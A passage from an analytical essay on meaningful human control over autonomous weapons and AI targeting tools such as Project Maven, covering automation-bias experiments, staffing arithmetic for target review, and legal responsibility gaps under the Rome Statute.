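| Level in the graded model | 4, acceptable as an agreed exception | 5, not acceptable | 3, or 2 if the officer really chooses among alternatives |

The ship's gun can be acceptable under all the accounts written since 2015, but for different reasons. Horowitz and Scharre, who count at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems of this kind, hold that people exercise control by setting the system's rules, switching it on and watching it. Under the graded model, the gun is acceptable only because it fires at objects, and level 4 would not be acceptable for a similar gun that fired at people. ICRAC's 2014 standard would probably exclude the ship's gun, since the crew has little time to deliberate about each missile.

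The accounts disagree most about the munition. Horowitz and Scharre hold that a trained user can have effective control over a weapon that nobody can recall, so a well-informed launch might be enough. Article 36 would ask whether the commander's original judgement still applied to a strike several hours later. If the munition passed over one village and then found a radar in another, Article 36 could treat the strike as a new attack that needed a new decision. The two sides could accept the same facts and still disagree, because Horowitz and Scharre apply the standard mainly to the decision to launch, while Article 36 applies it to each attack.

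An officer who sees only a label and a button knows little more than the person with the light bulb, even though the approved list looks best on paper because a person authorises every strike. The graded model lets a person merely approve planned targets because people selected them earlier, so its exception doesn't apply here, where the software did the selecting. So the officer would need either a real choice among targets or enough evidence to make the selection their own. Experiments could measure how often people in this position reject a machine's proposal.

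### Is the last operator the wrong place to look?

Human Rights Watch defines meaningful human control as control over the selection and engagement of targets, which draws attention to the moments just before a strike. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, objects in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that militaries spread control over many people and stages, so the last operator is the wrong place to look for it.

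Ordinary air strikes support Ekelhof's argument, because a pilot who bombs a planned target has usually had no part in choosing it. If meaningful control required the pilot to know everything about the target, many planned strikes would lack it even though dozens of people had examined them. A rule that covered only the last operator would also be easy to satisfy, since an army could automate all the earlier stages and leave one person to click "approve".

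The Dutch government drew a permissive conclusion from this kind of argument, and held that commanders can exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. That is plausible for a bridge or bunker whose position and use are known, but much less so for targets that turn up during a mission, or for a munition that is still searching hours after launch. An enemy could move a mobile radar next to a hospital in the meantime, and careful planning would not protect the patients unless someone could still intervene.

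Article 36 accepts that different people and systems may supply the information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings, but says this information must come together at some point where a person can make an informed judgement. Horowitz and Scharre don't require everyone involved to have the complete picture. They hold each person responsible for their own part, but warn against relying on others blindly.

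Article 36's condition seems necessary. Suppose one analyst confirms a building's location, a database describes it as a barracks, and a specialist calculates the right size of bomb. The commander sees that every step is complete and approves the strike. Each person may have done their job properly, yet nobody has compared the database entry with a recent photograph that shows a playground. Software can make this worse if one platform supplies several stages, because checks that look separate may then all depend on one wrong entry. Ekelhof's objection is a good reason to examine the whole process, but someone must still be able to see how the parts fit together and have the authority to stop the strike.

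### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that control is the wrong aim for military robots. They define control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in what it does. This oversight depends on a link that an enemy can jam, and waiting for a person gives up the speed that made the robots attractive. They consider it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy so that people can control them.

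Their alternative comes from mission command, which many Western armies claim to follow. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result they want and the risks they will accept, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues would let a machine act within the commander's intent in the same way, and even divide its task among other machines. They credit Devitt with introducing the term in 2023, in a proposal for advance instructions modelled on those patients leave about their medical care.

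Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report back, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this but has no connection, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it. They see the vehicle's decision as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show.

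That is probably the right decision for an ambulance. But the example is much less reassuring about weapons, because a commander's approval partway through an attack can't make a mistaken strike acceptable. If a munition lost its connection and then found a possible target just outside its permitted area, most people would want it not to attack, even if attacking seemed to serve the commander's intent.

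The comparison with subordinates also has a legal weakness. A lieutenant has their own duty to obey the law of war and can be punished for breaking it, while a machine has no such duty. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines. They would rely on training, testing and the military unit's established controls, and would hold the unit as a whole accountable. Tracing would still require at least one person in that unit to understand what the machine might do.

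Their criticism is strongest against accounts such as ICRAC's, which demand constant awareness and the ability to abort. It is weaker against Horowitz and Scharre, who never required continuous intervention, and against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who think a highly autonomous system can remain under human control. A commander using "meaningful human command" for an attack would still have to decide in advance what the machine could strike, where and for how long, and what it should do if it lost contact. SIPRI and the ICRC have already proposed most of these limits as forms of human control.

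## Does a person who approves a machine's proposal control the strike?

An officer who approves every target on a list may still have little control over the strikes, because the approval matters only if the officer would have refused a bad target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition suggests asking whether the officer would have answered differently if a building on the list were really a school.

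The main reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer may approve a strike on a building that the software mislabelled, or assume that no civilians are nearby because the software flagged none. People also make the opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement.

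Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after the Patriot air defence system made identification errors. Its crews were used to relying on the automated settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as an example of aversion. By their account, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot it down.

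### Speed, volume and screen design

A reviewer in a hurry will tend to accept a machine's proposal because checking it takes time. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), on an exercise in which one targeting cell used Maven to cut the time between detecting and attacking a target from hours to minutes.

The number of proposals has grown too. According to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures are the system's capacity, not the number of strikes carried out. Manson also told GZERO Media (2026) that the process has become so fast that its results are becoming harder to verify or cross-check.

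Reliable software can make people less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A person checking targets who has just seen 200 correct labels has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

Maven draws its yellow box on the screen before the analyst has formed an opinion, so the analyst starts from the machine's answer. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Agreeing that quickly could have been reasonable if the images showed tanks in an open field, but it would be much less so for buildings, whose use is hard to see from above.

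### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether its advice was correct.

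Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so more often when the task was harder and when they had done badly in practice. With an AI adviser, the estimated probability of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. The differences are modest, and changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was often right.

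Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the survey group in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was correct. When they looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the survey group about 18%.

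The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because only about half of the advice was correct, so participants would have had to reject roughly nine out of ten correct suggestions. The count probably includes trials where the advice agreed with their first answer and they had nothing to change.

Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two.

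### A robot that guesses

People deferred far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said it could be wrong, but participants didn't know its advice was random.

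| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Since participants were usually right at first, a robot that disagreed with them at random was usually wrong. A human-like appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants changed their identification in 65.1% of disagreements even with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. They were more likely to change it when they had been unsure, and less likely when they had first identified the target as civilian.

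The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the robot disagreed. But differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Participants in the easier aircraft rounds could check the advice against visible features, while those in the drone simulation had only a faint memory of an image. An officer who sees only a label and coordinates is in much the same position as the drone participants. One who can examine recent photographs and check where each piece of information came from has a better chance of noticing a mistake.

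Some of this deference may not be specific to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their choice. The study had no group that answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

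### Can volunteers stand in for a targeting staff?

Horowitz and Kahn defended studying the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The later West Point result counts against this argument, since cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as similar civilians.

Military training may not explain the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the comparison group, when AI tools had become more common, and they knew more about AI. They also got 77% of the practice rounds right. The comparison group got 52%, barely better than guessing, so its members had good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for practice scores, but they acknowledge they can't prove that training caused it. Cadets also aren't experienced targeting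 officers, and the researchers recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers.

Real targeting staff have advantages over these participants. They know the job, can ask colleagues and lawyers, and may have days to study a planned target. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures. But the experiments may also understate the problem. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, whereas a targeting shift lasts hours. The advisers in these studies were often wrong, and Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests people would be less alert with a system that was nearly always right.

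The experiments support the conclusion that deference depends heavily on people's skill and on the evidence they can check, but not that officers follow wrong advice 8% or 60% of the time. Kahn and colleagues add that a force could produce the same errors by ordering its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The orders would then be at fault, even if every reviewer were alert.

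### The arithmetic of review

In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they approve 20 wrong targets. If they catch 20%, they approve 40.

If the reviewers never reject a correct proposal, they approve 97% of the list in the first case and 99% in the second. The approval rates are almost the same, although twice as many errors get through in the second case. To tell the two cases apart, the army would have to know which proposals were wrong, for example by adding false targets to the list in a test.

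Now suppose that engineers improve the software until only 2% of its proposals are wrong, but reviewers relax and catch just 20% of the errors. Of 1,000 proposals, 20 are wrong and 16 of those get through. That is fewer than the 20 that careful reviewers missed before, so better software can more than make up for complacency. But if the army uses the new system to process 5,000 proposals, 80 errors get through.

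The time available to review each target depends on the number of reviewers. Twenty people reviewing for a full 12-hour shift have 14,400 minutes between them.

| Hypothetical staff, 12-hour shift | Time per target, 1,000 proposals | Time per target, 5,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, one check per target | 14.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 20 reviewers, two separate checks per target | 7.2 minutes per check | 1.4 minutes per check |
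| 5 reviewers, one check per target | 3.6 minutes | 43 seconds |

CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* studied army exercises in which the cell had 20 people. On the same assumptions, the cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war would have had 24 hours of staff time for each of 1,000 targets. But much of that staff did work that software now does, such as collecting data, so the comparison overstates how much checking has been lost.

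The table also leaves out any checking done before the shift begins. A force that strikes 1,000 targets on the first day of a war may have studied many of them for months, which is one reason a daily total cannot show how long anyone spent on a particular building. Earlier study protects civilians only if somebody also checks that the information is still current.

### What software can find that analysts miss

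Analysts without software also make mistakes, and they never see most of what the sensors collect. CSIS reports that some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before his colleagues had such tools, they spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. With computer vision, NGA analysts got through 40% more imagery in a year, according to the agency's director in Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*.

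Software has also found things that people overlooked. Kraus recounts a US raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. More than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage of the project, but a system that raises many false alarms can still be useful if someone has time to check them.

The same abilities could protect civilians. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), which argues for faster adoption of computer vision, describes software that compares new images with an earlier record of a place and reports what has changed. Running this software on sites already on a force's target list might alert an analyst to a new wall or playground.

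A US drone strike killed 10 civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul. The military had not used Maven for the strike, and a member of the Maven team later wrote that the civilians would have lived if the military had adopted the technology sooner. Nobody can test that claim, and Kraus considers the technology's overall effect on civilian deaths unclear, since more efficient targeting could also lead commanders to order more strikes.

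### Where the accuracy figures come from

After the Minab strike, Livingstone (2026) wrote in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Livingstone attributes these figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they were about two years old when the Iran war began and may not describe the models then in use.

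Other figures differ widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that the first algorithm reached about 80% accuracy in identifying people, vehicles and types of building in drone video a week after its combat trials began. That is hard to reconcile with Manson's account that early detections were mostly wrong, unless the two describe different tests or count errors differently. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving the models to "meet or exceed" human performance among Maven's successes, but the agency is describing its own product.

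Maven's accuracy figure measures whether software recognises an object in an image, so it doesn't mean that 40% of the targets Maven proposes are wrong. A detected truck becomes a target only after further steps. Recognising an object also doesn't establish that attacking it would be lawful, since a model could label a building correctly without identifying who was inside.

The comparison also leaves out how well analysts perform when they use Maven. They might do better than 84% if they corrected its mistakes and it found things they had missed, or worse if they accepted its wrong labels in place of their own correct ones. An armed force choosing a review procedure would need to measure the analyst and the software together.

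### What has been tried against deference

The West Point comparison gives some reason to think training helps, but researchers did not train one group and leave another untrained. On Horowitz and Kahn's curve, people with a moderate AI background changed their answers most often, so a short course might increase deference before deeper knowledge reduced it.

Explanations from the software can help or harm. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people examine the output critically and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

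Showing how reliable the system is may help people like the cadets, who responded to that information, but only if the information is accurate. Livingstone describes an experimental US Air Force targeting tool that was about 25% accurate in real conditions in 2021, although its confidence rating was 90%. That rating would have misled a reviewer who trusted it.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer, or to show the answer only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which such measures reduced overtrust, although the task was planning healthy meals. The aircraft and drone experiments already made people commit to an answer before they received advice, and most participants in the drone simulation still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Delaying the machine's answer is unlikely to help much if reviewers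 have no evidence to examine while they wait.

A second opinion might help more. Tossell and colleagues later gave their cadets the opposite recommendation, to protect civilians, and 28 of the 30 who had followed the first advice changed their choice again. The conflicting advice may have made them reconsider, or they may have followed whichever advice came last. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study can't show whether a second opinion catches errors.

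In the earlier hypothetical, a second reviewer who also caught 60% of the remaining errors would reduce the number getting through from 20 to 8. But with the same staff, each check would get half the time. If that lowered both reviewers' catch rate to 40%, 18 errors would get through, only two fewer than with one unhurried check. If both reviewers also relied on the same outdated database, the second might catch nothing the first had missed, and 30 would get through.

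## Who is responsible when software contributes to an unlawful strike?

If a wrong target gets past every reviewer and a missile kills people at a clinic, everyone involved may have an excuse. The reviewer trusted the software's label, the engineers had warned that labels are sometimes wrong, and the commander relied on both. Some philosophers think that with certain machines all these excuses could be valid, so no person could fairly be held responsible for the deaths. They call this a responsibility gap.

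A court can convict someone only if that person's conduct and state of mind match the definition of a crime, so a person can be morally at fault for an unlawful strike without being criminally guilty.

### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do. It applies this first to ordinary machines, whose manuals set out how they will behave. An operator who follows the manual therefore controls the machine and is responsible for the result. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

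Learning machines upset this arrangement because they change their own rules while in use. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that learns which terrain is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator never told it to go there, and the programmer could not have known what it would learn on Mars. Matthias thought such errors were unavoidable in machines that learn by trial and error, and that society was unlikely to give up those machines.

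Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) made a similar argument about war. In his example, an aircraft run by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Together, the two papers support the following argument:

1. A weapon is acceptable in war only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the wrongful deaths it causes.
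2. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could control or foresee it.
3. Neither the designers nor the commander can control or foresee what a sufficiently autonomous weapon will attack.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow bases the requirement that someone be responsible for deaths in war on respect. He argues that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidental deaths in war, but objects to a weapon that by its nature makes such deaths typical.

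He excuses the designers if they have disclosed that the weapon may attack the wrong target, since whoever deploys it then takes on the risk. He thinks a machine could be punished only if it could really suffer. If it could, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, and armies would have no reason to send it in a soldier's place.

The commander is harder to excuse. An officer who fires long-range artillery knows that some shells will land off target and is responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow considers this comparison, but replies that it treats a weapon sold as "smart" as if it were merely inaccurate. If the weapon really chooses its targets, the commander's orders influence the choice but don't determine it. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to be responsible for what they do.

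Sparrow wrote that existing autonomous weapons were still like artillery. His argument therefore doesn't cover a munition that dives at any radar signal matching its target profile and has no goals of its own. But he thought a version of the problem could arise with decision-support systems. He asks whether we can still hold a fighter pilot responsible when the pilot relies on an AI display that marks aircraft as friend or foe and the display is wrong.

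### What the critics deny

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that commanders remain responsible for what they cannot foresee in detail. They note that Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is plainly responsible for killings by the children he armed. Similarly, it is negligent to give a learner driver the keys and stay at home, even if nobody could have predicted the particular crash.

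This argument is convincing when the commander had reason to think the weapon was unreliable. It is less convincing if the weapon had passed demanding tests and then did something unprecedented. We don't usually blame someone for a crash because they lent their car to a licensed driver with a good record.

Other critics deny that the machine chooses anything. In a survey of the debate, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, Oimann (2023) finds that people who compare autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons tend to see no responsibility gap, while those who compare them to soldiers tend to see one. The lawyer Marco Sassòli, who is in the first group, holds that weapons differ in kind from soldiers, however sophisticated the weapon. His view seems right for the munitions described earlier, because a person has chosen the target profile, the area and the time.

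Responsibility can also be shared. Oimann cites Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, who argue that anyone who risked the harm, or contributed to it even slightly, can be held responsible. Many people would then each bear a little responsibility, rather than nobody bearing any. Oimann objects that an engineer's responsibility for designing a safe weapon is different from responsibility for attacking a particular building.

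She also separates the gap from "the problem of many hands", in which a group is responsible for a wrong but it is hard to say which members should answer for it. Adding people does not reduce anyone's share of responsibility, so a commander who skipped a check is no less at fault because an engineer was careless too. But sharing responsibility helps close the gap only if somebody was at fault. If ten people all did their jobs properly, their small contributions don't add up to wrongdoing.

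Another reply is that some responsibility gaps are tolerable. Simpson and Müller compare weapons to bridges, which engineers build to withstand certain loads and conditions. They call this required degree of reliability the tolerance level. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, nobody is to blame for the deaths. With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product is good enough. If a malaria drug may acceptably cause hallucinations in 1 patient in 1,000, regulators have to look at the overall rate to judge the drug.

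Simpson and Müller accept that it could be permissible to deploy a weapon that attacked, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, with nobody to blame for the civilian's death. For this to be permissible, the weapon must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They also distinguish blame from responsibility. A company that sells a worthwhile drug may owe compensation to the people the drug harms, even if the company is not to blame.

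According to this reply, not every wrongful death requires someone to answer for it. The reply depends on a comparison with human soldiers, and Simpson and Müller leave the result of that comparison open. In *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) disputes both the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people and the idea that war will always leave gaps in accountability for mistakes.

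### What a state owes for its own forces

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. This rule appears in the Hague Convention of 1907 and in Additional Protocol I, and both provide for compensation. The rule applies whether the soldiers used a rifle, a loitering munition or a ranked list of targets. Even Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which argues that autonomous weapons would create a serious accountability gap, accepts that responsibility could be assigned to the state relatively easily.

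States can more easily deny responsibility for armed groups they support than for their own forces. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered attacks by the contras, rebels the United States had backed against Nicaragua's government. According to Human Rights Watch, the court found that the United States had unlawfully interfered in Nicaragua but was not responsible for the contras' own violations, because it lacked "effective control" of the operations. An army that passed a target list to a militia might rely on this rule, but not for strikes by its own pilots.

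A claimant must still show that the strike broke the law. If the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target and made a reasonable mistake, there may have been no breach. The claimant also needs a court, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. A successful claim requires the state to pay compensation but does not send anyone to prison.

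### War crimes and the state of mind they require

Only people can commit war crimes, as the Graduate Institute's *Who is criminally responsible for the commission of war crimes* explains. To convict someone, a prosecutor must usually prove both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind.

The standard reference is the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, although the United States has not joined it. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it, or if they are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted that phrase to mean virtual certainty, so knowing that a consequence might occur is not enough.

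The most relevant crimes are intentionally directing an attack at civilians or at civilian buildings. An officer who attacks a school, honestly believing it is a barracks, commits neither crime, even if the belief is careless. This was true long before anyone used software to find targets, but software may make such mistaken beliefs more common. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, extends the concept of a responsibility gap to cases where a person relies on an algorithm and lacks the required state of mind.

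Other courts have set a lower threshold. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness when it tried people for attacks on civilians, so a defendant could be guilty if they recognised the danger and went ahead anyway. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians while its operator fails to stop it. Under a recklessness standard, the operator could be guilty only if they saw the danger and let the attack continue.

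The Asser Institute's *New publication Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an article by Marta Bo on people who work alongside targeting software. Bo argues that in most of these situations prosecutors could not meet even the lower threshold of proving that the person foresaw the harm and accepted it, because automation changes the conditions in which people perceive risks. A reviewer who misses an error because they trust the software is therefore harder to convict.

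### Commanders and their subordinates

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if three things are true:

- they knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes;
- they failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them;
- the crimes resulted from their failure to exercise proper control.

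Lawyers call this command responsibility. It might seem a natural way to deal with a robot that acts like a soldier.

Human Rights Watch explains that command responsibility would not work for a robot's actions because it depends on a crime by a subordinate, and a machine has no guilty mind and so cannot commit one. Even if courts ignored this, the commander might have had no warning. It is unclear whether a mistake by one robot would put its commander on notice about every robot running the same software, or only about that robot. The commander might also be unable to stop an attack that happened too quickly or after the robot had lost its communications link, and could not punish the robot afterwards.

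Autonomous weapons are useful because they act faster than people can and in places where people can't supervise them. Human Rights Watch argues that, for the same reasons, a commander can truthfully say that they neither knew about an unlawful attack nor could have stopped it. Anyone who deploys such a weapon in order to kill civilians is still guilty, but ordinary use could produce unlawful killings for which nobody faces trial. If commanders know this, they have less reason to be careful. Human Rights Watch considers this lack of accountability a further reason to ban the weapons.

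Those who think existing law is enough can answer that the machine should be compared to a weapon, not a subordinate. The commander who launches it would then be the attacker, and could be responsible even if no subordinate is guilty. Launching a weapon without being able to limit its attacks to military targets already breaks the rule against indiscriminate attacks. Oimann lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the countries that consider existing humanitarian law sufficient.

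That answer is persuasive about who has the legal duties. It also makes the problem of warning less serious, since a mistake by one machine is good evidence about others with identical software, whereas one soldier's crime is weak evidence about the rest of the unit. But it doesn't lower the threshold in Article 30. A commander who launches a weapon carelessly may break the law of war, and make the state responsible, without committing a crime that the International Criminal Court could try. Existing law therefore covers autonomous weapons about as well as bombs and artillery, and it seldom punishes people for honest mistakes with any of them.

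*Mind the Gap* excludes weapons whose targets a person reviews and can veto, so its argument does not cover decision-support systems. With these systems, the commander's subordinates are people, who can commit crimes. But if an analyst honestly mistakes a clinic for a command post, there is again no underlying crime for which the commander could be liable under Article 28.

### Suing the armed forces or the manufacturer

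Victims might instead sue for compensation, since civil courts can often hold a defendant liable for carelessness alone. *Mind the Gap* finds that such lawsuits are largely blocked in the United States. The military is immune from suits over wartime combat, acts committed abroad, and policy decisions, which probably include its choice of weapons.

Military contractors have similar protection. They are immune if they designed a weapon to government specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. They are also immune from civil claims about acts committed in wartime.

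Even without these immunities, a claimant would have to prove that the product was defective. A wrong strike doesn't prove this, because the software may have worked as designed in a situation its programmers had not foreseen. Lawyers often show that a design was defective by pointing to a safer alternative, but a new kind of weapon may not have one. Victims in another country would also need money and technical experts.

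A government could pay victims without requiring proof of fault. Human Rights Watch considers this useful but insufficient, because paying victims does not assign blame or deter future attacks.

### What did the commander know about 200 targets?

Suppose a commander approves 200 targets. Tests have shown that each target has an independent 5% chance of being misidentified, and the commander knows this. For simplicity, assume that every misidentified target is a civilian building.

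Each of the 200 strikes has a 95% chance of hitting what it should, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95^200, or about 0.0035%. The expected number of errors is ten, and the chance of five or more is about 97%. The commander therefore knows almost for certain that the list contains civilian buildings, but doesn't know which targets they are.

| Legal test | What it requires | Result for this commander |
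|---|---|---|
| Precautions under the law of war | Everything feasible to verify each target | A breach if a feasible check would have caught some of the errors |
| War crime of attacking civilians, with Article 30 | Intent to attack civilians, and knowledge that they or their buildings are the target | Probably not met for any single strike |
| War crime of attacking civilians, with recklessness | Awareness of the danger and a decision to accept it | Arguable, and stronger if the commander refused an easy check |
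| Command responsibility, Article 28 | A crime by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about | Not met if the staff made honest mistakes |

A prosecutor might try to treat the whole list as one attack. The commander would then be virtually certain that the attack would hit civilian buildings, which seems to satisfy Article 30. But the crime also requires directing an attack at civilians or their buildings, and the commander would reply that every strike was aimed at something believed to be military.

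The Rome Statute separately criminalises launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. If mistaken strikes count towards that harm, treating the list as one attack again makes the commander's knowledge easier to prove. However, combining the strikes could also help the defence, because the court would compare the harm with the attack's overall military advantage, which for 190 correct strikes could be very large.

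This result depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that all 200 entries came from one database with a 5% chance of being completely wrong. The expected number of errors would still be ten, but there would be a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 200. The commander would no longer know that the list contained an error, although the average harm would be the same.

The duty to take precautions is probably the most useful of these tests, because an attacker can breach it without intending to harm civilians. International humanitarian law sets no permitted error rate. Additional Protocol I requires attackers, in case of doubt, to presume that a school or a home is not being used for military purposes, but it doesn't define how much doubt triggers that presumption. If another check of recent photographs would reduce the error rate from 5% to 2%, the expected number of errors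 across 200 targets would fall from ten to four. A commander with time for that check would find it hard to justify skipping it.

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, warn that this duty could weaken in practice. Courts judge commanders by what is reasonable, and if thousands of rapid strikes become normal, a very short check may come to seem reasonable. Woodcock and Dorsey add that a commander's legal position depends heavily on what he or she knew or should have known about the risk.

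The commander's knowledge can also change during the operation. If the commander learns from damage reports that three of the first 50 strikes hit clinics because of the same database fault, there is a specific reason to recheck similar entries. Continuing without rechecking them would look much more like recklessness than the original approval did.

By contrast, a commander who never learned the error rate would be harder to convict under Article 30. An army could therefore protect its officers by not testing its software, but that would make it easier to argue that the army had failed to take feasible precautions. If the manufacturer told the army about the 5% error rate, Sparrow would assign responsibility to whoever deployed the software. If it knowingly understated the rate as 1%, the army would have expected two errors instead of ten, and the manufacturer might lose the immunity that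 protects contractors who are honest with the government.

The example also shows a problem with Simpson and Müller's conditions. Suppose that the software is more accurate than analysts working alone but, as in the earlier calculation about review, leads to more errors in total because the army strikes many more targets. The software makes civilians safer if we compare error rates. But Simpson and Müller's test concerns the risk that civilians face from the whole force, and the software increases that risk unless the extra strikes spare civilians in some other way, for example by shortening the war.

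### Real gaps and false ones

In one version of the clinic strike, the weapon has passed thorough tests, its commander uses it within the limits its designers set, and the staff have checked recent photographs. Nobody has any reason to expect a failure, but a previously unknown defect sends the missile into the clinic. If nobody should have acted differently, no person is at fault. Matthias would call this a responsibility gap, while Simpson and Müller would say that people remain responsible for the weapon but nobody is to blame. The state might still pay compensation.

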